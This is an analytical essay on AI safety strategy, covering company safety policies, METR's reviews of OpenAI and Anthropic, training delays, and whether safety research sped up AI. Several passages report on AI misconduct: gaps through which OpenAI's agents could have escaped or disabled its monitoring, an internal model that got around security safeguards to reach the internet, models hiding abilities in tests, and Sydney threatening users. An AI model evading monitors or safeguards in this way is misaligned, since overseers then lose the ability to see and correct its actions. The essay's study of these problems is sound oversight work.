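Many AI safety projects prevent harm only if other people act. For example, a *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do things such as help make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Even if the evaluators publish an accurate result on time, their work may prevent no harm if the developer releases the model unchanged.

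### The 2024 safety plan

In *Have we already lost?* (2026), Lawrence Chan sets out the three steps of the AI safety movement's plan, as he understood it in mid-2024, and the assumptions behind them. The last column adds who else had to act.

| Step | Main assumption | What others had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Buy time | Nobody could halt AI development soon, but companies might promise to pause once it became truly dangerous | Companies keep their promises, or governments enforce them |
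| Get useful research out of AI | People couldn't make advanced AI safe in time without AI's help, and fairly weak models could do much of the work | Companies spend computing power on safety that they could have spent on better products |
| Turn that research into technical and policy solutions | People could describe the problems clearly enough for AI that is only reliable on easily checked tasks | Companies and governments adopt the solutions |

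Methods for keeping AI under control only had to work on models that could make researchers two or three times as productive. People thought least about the third step, and many hoped to improvise it.

Chan writes that, to a large extent, "the community did actually do the plan". Supporters invested heavily in Anthropic, which they saw as a place to do research and try out voluntary commitments. They also steered talented people towards evaluations, partly to build political will and partly because a promise to stop at a certain danger level needs a test for that level. Others developed safety methods for existing models, or explored subjects such as mechanistic interpretability, where AI might later take over the research.

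The results were mixed. By early 2026 Chan thought that individual companies were unlikely to keep voluntary promises, and the US government had become openly hostile to much of the movement's work. The plan was supposed to create more time, but AI had advanced quickly, which left less time to carry it out. The second step had gone better, because improvised methods for aligning current models worked better than he had expected. There is less evidence about the third, but the useless evaluations that models designed for METR suggest that AI still struggles with safety work that is hard to check.

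Chan does not think the movement has lost. Almost nobody wants to die because of misaligned AI, the American public distrusts the industry, and he has become more hopeful that governments outside the US will have some influence. One reader objected that he had described "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, and that other groups had worked to keep other plans viable.

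### What companies promised and what they changed

A *frontier safety policy* is an AI company's published commitment to evaluate its models and to add safeguards or stop if they reach stated levels of danger. METR proposed the idea in 2023 and worked on it with Anthropic, which calls its own version a responsible scaling policy. If a company decides in advance which test results would make it stop, it doesn't have to make that decision while a valuable model is waiting for release.

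| | First version | Later loosened | Later tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | September 2023: pause training if the safeguards for the next danger level aren't ready | February 2026: dropped the promise to pause whatever rivals do | February 2026: regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| **OpenAI** | December 2023: don't release a model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and don't develop one rated above "high" | April 2025: may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones; stopped tracking persuasion | April 2025: began studying other risks, such as models that hide their abilities in tests |
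| **Google DeepMind** | May 2024: test for "critical capability levels" and respond when a model gets close | February 2025: may follow its own protocols only if other developers adopt similar ones | September 2025: added manipulation and resistance to shutdown, and reviews before some large internal uses |

Even Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its rules in an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it might soon cause a global catastrophe. In 2026 the company gave much more weight to ordinary competition, promising a delay only if its leaders think that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its rivals carried on.

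Chan thinks OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies are the next best after Anthropic's, but much less strict. Many other companies' policies contain nothing about withdrawing a model. He thinks Elon Musk's xAI may already have broken its own policy.

The policies have affected what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter filters and security. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later. But both companies could still sell their products. Days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard the model had to meet to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle it.

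Most of the loosened terms let a company do less if its rivals do less, while many of the tightened ones require it to look for more dangers or publish more about them. The 2026 policies should therefore produce more evidence of danger than those of 2023, but they commit companies less firmly to acting on it. This shifts more of the responsibility for acting to governments.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those that airlines and nuclear plants use. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still writing the framework.

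### Paying for evidence

Philanthropists have spent tens of millions of dollars to find out what AI systems can do. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors, raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. In late 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals for harder tests of AI agents. In early 2025 it asked for better capability evaluations in general and offered between $200,000 and $5 million per project.

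Critics doubted from the start that evidence would lead to action. In 2023 some accused the people behind responsible scaling policies of helping companies make continued scaling look safe. Others wanted funders to slow the race directly. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he didn't think the world could be persuaded to clamp down on AI unconditionally. He thought it more feasible to get agreement that developers must stop unless they can show a system is safe, and such a rule needs standards and monitoring.

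A colleague who worked on the funder's AI governance grants later gave a second, personal reply. The colleague said that public argument can achieve only limited results while the evidence of danger is unclear and AI has caused few deaths. The colleague thought most concrete progress, such as the government safety institutes and company policies, had come from people working behind the scenes for years.

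These replies explain why a conditional rule needs evaluations, but they don't show that anyone will obey the rule. Suppose a test catches half of all dangerous models and companies act on a tenth of the warnings. The test then stops 5% of dangerous models. A test that catches 90% would raise this to 9%, while getting companies to act on half of the original test's warnings would raise it to 25%. A funder who pays only for better tests can't raise it above 10%.

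In 2023 Karnofsky hoped that people who disagreed about AI risk could agree on conditional promises. Anthropic, which had gone furthest with such promises, dropped its most demanding one, a promise to pause, within two and a half years. Karnofsky had joined the company by then and supported the decision.

### METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

In autumn 2026, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), agents could have kept hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. The researchers also estimated that only 75–94% of the agent activity from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring.

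By the time METR published its findings on 22 October, OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, though METR has not checked this. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system in which probes read a model's internal activity, other models review what it does, and AI agents investigate suspicious cases before people respond. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, but it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

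Here evidence led to action within weeks, but OpenAI had good reasons of its own to act. The repairs didn't require it to delay a product, and a company doesn't want its own agents to escape its control.

METR's findings about Anthropic were harder to act on. In August Anthropic had published a report on the risks from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic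 couldn't fix that with a software patch. It would need better methods for detecting misalignment, or would have to wait until it had them.

Two weeks later METR published a second review, based on much more access to Anthropic's data. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's best tests of this ability were no longer informative because the models did too well on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a new threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report. So Anthropic sets the threshold, judges whether its models have reached it, and can change it, while METR has no power beyond disagreeing in public.

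Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Amodei had promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in the Constellation research centre alongside some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

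METR's record since then supports part of this criticism. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, but let METR publish it without redactions or changes to its conclusions. In November, METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers advance faster. This is a plausible reason, and a good one if the aim is to slow the race, but without the evidence a legislator has to take much of METR's assessment on trust.

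It is also hard to tell which changes Anthropic made because of the reviews. In March and May 2026, METR had reviewed two versions of earlier reports, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version. Better documents are useful, but they don't make a model safer by themselves. On 30 November, less than six weeks after the first of the autumn reviews, Anthropic announced a more expensive step.

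### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei said Anthropic had postponed its next model's *pretraining* (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It would use the delay mainly to protect the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

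CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

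The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei has also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

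| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
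| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |

The estimate for pretraining is small because it assumes Anthropic's other research continues. As a simplified example, suppose the new model would make Anthropic's researchers 6% faster than the model they already have. If they get it 42 days late, they lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. A waiting period delays AI progress more, even if it is shorter, because it applies again to every new model. Its effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

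These figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. That figure also includes only the effect of starting pretraining late, but moving more than 100 people to other work could slow Anthropic's research directly.

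Amodei regards six weeks as a very substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose a good part of its lead to a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped slower development might gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals fall far short of that.

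The AI Futures estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit, which would depend on how likely a theft was without the added security.

Some readers of Amodei's announcement doubted that the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have switched its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim about something so public. A third thought the staff moves and security work showed that the company was making a real sacrifice.

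Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders also proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems should become. The delay disproves the strongest form of the critics' worry, that companies will never slow down because of safety. But OpenAI acted after a dramatic failure, and evaluations are supposed to make companies act before one happens.

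### Did voluntary work prepare the ground for law?

Defenders of evaluations and company policies can concede that the promises were weak but argue that this work made later laws possible. A legislator who wants developers to publish safety frameworks can copy an existing one, and an inspector can use tests that somebody has already tried. On this view, funders were partly paying for a government response in 2025 or later, so judging the policies by what companies did voluntarily in 2024 misses much of their value.

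Several laws fit this account. Sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frontier safety policies. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish such policies and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires evaluations and stated risk levels. A signatory must not go ahead if it judges the risk unacceptable by the criteria in its own framework.

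Evaluators have also taken their evidence directly to politicians. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. The hearing followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had investigated the incident a month earlier. Without METR, the senators would have had to rely more on the companies' own accounts.

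Amodei's legislative proposals would make more voluntary practices mandatory. Lifland quotes his recommendations that companies assess the risks whenever they start to train or internally use a new frontier model, admit embedded evaluators, and accept testing by the government or by organisations it licenses. The government could also block a release or a training run. The AI Futures Project supports all of these proposals. Congress has not passed them. If it did, an evaluator's warning could reach someone with the power to stop a company, but laws based on company policies can have the same weaknesses as those policies. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to keep its promises but lets it weaken them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

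The effect of the voluntary work is also uncertain. Governments already require safety tests for medicines and aircraft, so they might have written similar rules for AI without it. But SB 53 closely resembles existing company policies, so those policies probably influenced at least its form. They may have made the law easier to pass, but they may also have led legislators to accept less than they would otherwise have demanded, and either effect could be larger.

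#### Could a law fail in the same way?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects that requiring companies to prove their models safe would not work yet, even if outside auditors could halt development. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would rely on personal judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover predicts that companies would continue developing AI dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

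He prefers limits that don't require anyone to interpret ambiguous evidence, such as banning companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they use for it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested shared limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other limits, and warn that developers could manipulate the measure. Perplexity, like the compute thresholds already in law, is also a proxy that might stop tracking the danger.

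*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company pause without waiting for a test result. The company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. Irving disagrees with the common view that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if their rivals do. He argues that each company would then have to act on unclear evidence about what the others were doing, which companies rarely do. His plan needs no agreement at the start, but most of its benefit still depends on a rival stopping too.

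These alternatives make it harder to call the 2024 plan a bad choice. Its supporters were right that AI was advancing quickly, they chose the plan because of that belief, and critics had warned them in 2023 that companies might not keep their promises. But showing that they chose badly also requires a better option that was available then, and an immediate pause would have required even more cooperation from companies and governments than a conditional promise did. It is easier to argue that the planners could have put more effort into the third step, and that funders could have spent more on making sure that somebody with authority would act on the evaluations they paid for.

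One of METR's reviewers now thinks the balance should shift further. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects that superintelligence could arrive in early 2028 if nothing slows development. He argues that most people in nontechnical AI safety work have theories of change unlikely to work within 6 to 12 months. He thinks they should instead try to persuade AI companies or the state of California to slow or pause development, or prepare to lobby the federal government after a much worse incident. He would still have outside researchers measure AI progress and investigate incidents, because anyone who tries to enforce a pause will need those measurements.

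## Interventions that push the trend they were meant to guard against

Some interventions can leave the world worse off because they change the course of AI as well as relying on a prediction about it. For example, a safety researcher who discovers how to make a language model follow instructions also makes the model easier to sell, and the sales help pay for a more powerful one. By contrast, an evaluation that produces a warning nobody acts on wastes only some money and time.

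People who are right early about AI can do more to speed up the trend they want to guard against. When only ten people work on a problem, one more good researcher matters a great deal, and later researchers build on the results. Someone who thought powerful AI was impossible would never have been in a position to bring it closer.

Suppose a project does safety work that would have taken everyone else *s* months, but brings dangerous AI forward by *a* months. The others lose *a* months of work, so the project helps only if *s* is greater than *a*. If *s* is 6, the project gains two months when *a* is 4 and loses six when *a* is 12. This calculation assumes that safety research goes equally fast whatever models exist. If researchers learn much more from powerful models than from weak ones, the lost months are mostly early, unproductive ones, and losing them matters less. Many people who defend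 work on powerful models believe something like this.

### How Richard Ngo thinks safety work sped up AI

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that researchers who set out to make AI safe did a great deal to make it powerful. He worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and he includes himself in the criticism. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The alignment community, meaning the people trying to make advanced AI do what humans want, planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities.
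2. Its members came to justify projects by their counterfactual impact, and a person who wants a particular job can usually imagine an alternative world that favours taking it.
3. They rarely criticised powerful people in public, so bad justifications survived.
4. Work that mainly made AI more capable therefore passed as alignment research at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.
5. Nobody should trust people with great power if they tend to produce the opposite of what they intended, or trust a community that doesn't hold them to account.

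Ngo calls the tendency in the last step "pessimization". He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't think anyone can work that out reliably. His conclusion is about whom to trust. One reader objected that he can't avoid the question, because many of the people he criticises had always accepted some acceleration in exchange for other benefits. To show that they failed by their own standards, he would have to show that the harm from acceleration outweighed those benefits.

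The fourth step depends partly on prosaic AI, which Ngo describes as both a prediction and a research strategy. Paul Christiano, the researcher who did most to develop the idea, made the prediction and proposed that safety researchers work on aligning AI of that kind. He then joined OpenAI, where colleagues were building similar systems for different reasons. In Ngo's account, people took Christiano's successful predictions as evidence for OpenAI's research and overall strategy, and Christiano didn't publicly correct them. But safety researchers could have accepted the prediction and still waited, or campaigned against such AI, instead of helping to build it.

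Ngo also describes how the justifications grew longer. Researchers first worked directly on how to supervise an AI smarter than its supervisors. Christiano and others then developed training methods they hoped would improve supervision. Dario Amodei, who was at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, built larger language models partly so that researchers could try those methods on them. Each step might have been reasonable, but by the end someone could describe building one of the world's most powerful models as a contribution to safety.

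*Safetywashing* provides some independent evidence that the label had become vague. The study compared safety benchmarks with general measures of ability and found that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with ability. A company that scored better on one of those might only have built a more capable model. But this doesn't settle whether anyone was insincere, since a more capable model may also be better at understanding what people want.

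### The founding of OpenAI

In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges and a promise to spread the benefits of AI widely.

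Fear that one company would control a very powerful technology was a sensible reason to want a second developer, but a second developer also gives the first a reason to hurry. Ngo calls Altman's reasoning "jumping down the slippery slope", meaning that someone treats an outcome as so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and then contributes a lot. OpenAI only partly kept to its plan to be open. By early 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had written to colleagues that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI.

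It's unclear whether Google would have built large language models at about the same time anyway. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind them, in 2017. But Ngo recalls that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, the few people there who thought seriously about human-level AI mostly expected it to come from agents in virtual worlds. DeepMind paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. It started its first large language model in 2020, after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language was enough. Google's leaders didn't commit the whole company to the race until ChatGPT alarmed them.

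In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao concludes that only OpenAI could have started such a race, because of its rich backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks she gives too little weight to the falling price of computing, which would eventually have let many others train a large language model. A reader who defended the safety community guessed that the community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. One of Anthropic's critics guessed that OpenAI alone had brought it forward by at least a few years. The two guesses are fairly close, but neither comes from a model or a data set.

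OpenAI's founders may not all have been motivated by a belief about risk. Ngo remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would be safer because it would leave less unused hardware for a later, sudden jump. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would greatly increase the amount of hardware, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. If Ngo is right, OpenAI was not a well-meant plan that went wrong for Altman, though it would still be one for the researchers and donors who supported it because they wanted AI to be safe.

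### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

One of those donors, Open Philanthropy, announced a grant to OpenAI in March 2017 of $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, stated that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art, so it was clear that the grant would not pay only for safety research.

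Ngo points out that Open Philanthropy seemed to be adding 3% to a billion-dollar project but ended up giving over 20% of the charitable money OpenAI ever received. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* reports that tax filings show donations of only $133.2 million up to 2021. The grant looks large or small depending on what one compares it with:

| Compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
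| Pledges when OpenAI launched | $1 billion | 3% |
| Donations it actually received up to 2021 | $133.2 million | 23% |
| Its spending in 2017, against one year of the grant | about $32 million | 32% |
| Donations plus Microsoft's first investment, in 2019 | $1.13 billion | 3% |

The third row is probably the most useful for judging the grant's early effect. With the grant, OpenAI could hire more people and rent more computing power while it trained its first GPT models. But by the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, Microsoft's money mattered far more.

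A project doesn't necessarily go short of money when a donor refuses to fund it. In the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one participant remembered that Altman had been happy for Open Philanthropy to join but had told it "no worries if not". The same person thought critics wrongly assumed that OpenAI might never have got started without the grant. Another replied that most critics imagined only that OpenAI would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from an investor.

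The grant to OpenAI was mainly meant to buy influence. A commenter on *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) suggested that it might instead have been paying for a safety programme that OpenAI found hard to fund. Someone replied by quoting the grant page, according to which the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". The board seat is therefore the right basis for judging the grant.

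Karnofsky used his seat on OpenAI's board to press the company's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but a participant in the later discussion admitted that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. Karnofsky left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, also joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Directors who cared about safety could legally remove the chief executive, but they couldn't make the removal last when the staff and Microsoft opposed it.

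Two people who debated the grant disagreed about what trade would have been worthwhile. One thought that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment in exchange for making the AI race 0.001% faster would be an amazingly good trade. The other leaned towards thinking that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, though a decent counterargument might have changed their mind. If transformative AI takes ten years to arrive, 0.001% of that time is less than an hour and 0.1% is about four days. A third of OpenAI's yearly budget could easily have sped it up by more than four days. But OpenAI was only one developer, and nobody has measured how much more its staff thought about alignment because Karnofsky was on the board.

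The grant also involved a conflict of interest, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. They may have given him good information about OpenAI, but they were poorly placed to tell him not to fund it. The $30 million could instead have funded MIRI for about 15 years at its 2016 budget, although Open Philanthropy had reasons to doubt that MIRI's research would help.

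### Human feedback and the making of ChatGPT

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Researchers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

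If A scores one point higher than B, for example, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The researchers then train the original model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues published an early version in 2017. It taught simulated agents tasks that are hard to define in a formula, such as a backflip, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano saw the method as a step towards *iterated amplification*, in which people supervise a powerful AI with the help of many weaker ones. Irving had a related plan for two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge.

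The researchers needed better language models to test such ideas. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia chips. According to Ngo, Christiano opposed the push within OpenAI for larger models, while Irving supported it.

In early 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Making a small model more useful than a much larger one is commercially valuable. ChatGPT, which followed in November 2022, combined ideas from InstructGPT with much of the code from WebGPT, a project to let a model search the internet. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

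Several researchers joined WebGPT because they cared about alignment. One argument was that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Another OpenAI researcher remembers telling everyone involved then that this was obviously not a good reason. So at least here, people could have seen the weakness beforehand.

#### Christiano's defence

Christiano has argued that RLHF wasn't very important to ChatGPT's success. He thinks the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had just trained the model to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies with the InstructGPT comparison and adds that the larger model had also learned from good examples. But OpenAI's sentence about the comparison refers to the larger model only as GPT-3, and InstructGPT's training began with examples written by people. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, the comparison measures the combined effect of examples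 and feedback, so it can't show that examples alone would have been much worse.

The comparison has another weakness. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the same kind of people who then rated it, which probably exaggerates the difference. Ngo accepted that correcting for this might shrink the figure a lot, but he still finds it suspicious that Christiano's defence didn't discuss the result.

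Other evidence suggests that feedback did matter. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, sometimes threatened users and pleaded with them in early 2023, which Ngo attributes to a lack of RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, doubted the method until his staff used it on a chatbot called Sparrow, and said afterwards that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Neither example shows how long other companies would have taken to find RLHF or something nearly as good. DeepMind and Anthropic had RLHF chatbots in 2022, but people who had worked on the method at OpenAI helped build them.

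Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, defends the work on scientific grounds. He argues that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate was helping or the model was just learning from human judgements, because nobody would have tested the simpler method. Marks says he would have made the same choices as Christiano. Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a harsh critic of such work, praised a follow-up paper on summarising text because its researchers had realised that the method would break down if they optimised too hard for the reward model's score, and had measured how much.

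Christiano also left OpenAI in 2021 to start a small group working on alignment theory, which counts against the idea that he mainly wanted power or money. Ngo answers that several years at a leading company already bring most of the job's prestige and money, but that doesn't explain why Christiano gave up the rest.

RLHF is hard to judge because it is part of the reason today's chatbots refuse many dangerous requests, but companies would also have struggled to sell them without a method like it. To call it a bad choice, a critic would need to know how much sooner it made AI profitable and how much worse chatbots would have behaved if companies had used the next best method.

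### Anthropic

In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. Many people in the safety community supported them, some by investing and others by encouraging engineers to apply. The founders argued that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and that a careful company at the frontier could set an example for its rivals.

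Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that few such assistants existed at the time, so Anthropic was creating a new kind of product to have something to align. In the paper, Anthropic reasoned that language models had become good enough to study directly, and that researchers would need a good excuse not to.

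Amodei says Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. Ngo credits the company for this restraint, but it has since become one of the leading developers. He finds it significant that no employee has publicly resigned over the change. He also thinks Anthropic overlooks how much Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic now says it must win.

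Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's 2020 paper about scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing power. The paper persuaded many people elsewhere that larger models would keep getting better. Ngo accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold it back, but retracted the accusation after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months and that Amodei may have opposed publishing it.

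#### Where the safety researchers went

A participant in the discussion guessed that about 90% of Anthropic's staff work on capabilities. They suggested that without the company there might have been many more groups like Redwood Research and METR, and larger safety teams at other companies. If the guess is right, about 10 of every 100 Anthropic employees work on safety. The company has then reduced the number of safety researchers if more than 10 of those 100 would otherwise have done safety work elsewhere.

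Nobody knows whether they would have. Some of the founders had already spent years making OpenAI's models larger, and many of the engineers hired since might have gone to Google. A headcount also leaves out how much more a safety researcher can do with access to a leading model. Chris Olah's team, for example, could study Claude's internal workings in ways that outsiders could not.

Marks thinks that speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way for someone to improve the world. He recommends METR, Redwood, the government safety institutes and the companies' own safety teams. He doesn't think Anthropic needs more safety-minded people in its capabilities teams, because it already has many and its leaders respond to good arguments. His advice is more convincing because he works at Anthropic, but it is about what to do now, and the first 50 safety-minded people in those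 teams may have mattered more than the next 50.

Marks compared himself to an engineer who improves the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps the army fight. To check that he isn't just helping Anthropic win, he asks himself whether he would be glad for every developer to have his results. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more commercially valuable. Ngo liked the analogy and expects that engineers who improve the aim of weapons would also have trouble publishing.

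Anthropic has also published a safety policy and postponed a model, which few of its rivals would have done without its example. A supporter can argue that such a company will back a pause when it matters most. Ngo worries that its leaders will instead decide that the world needs them too much to let the company fall behind. Anthropic hasn't yet had to make such decisions, so its record can't show which prediction is right.

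### The argument for moving faster now

An *overhang* is unused potential, such as a large stock of chips that nobody has yet used to train AI. The worry is that somebody will suddenly use it all. On this view, advancing AI now can make it safer, because less unused potential will be left when AI becomes dangerous. Progress will then be slower in the final stages, so governments and researchers will have more time to respond to systems that are close to dangerous.

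Christiano used the argument to defend both RLHF and investment in AI agents. He described low investment in agents as "dry tinder" that would burn quickly once companies saw how much money they could make. He would also rather see a training run for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company that starts from the lower figure can increase its spending faster.

To see when this works, suppose the world's stock of chips starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. AI becomes alarming when a developer trains a model with 8 units and dangerous at 32. An early developer uses the whole stock from the start. A late one uses 1 unit until it sees the potential, then takes six months to expand to the whole stock.

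| | Alarming | Dangerous | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers start now | Year 3 | Year 5 | 24 months |
| Developers start in year 5 | Year 5.3 | Year 5.5 | about 2 months |
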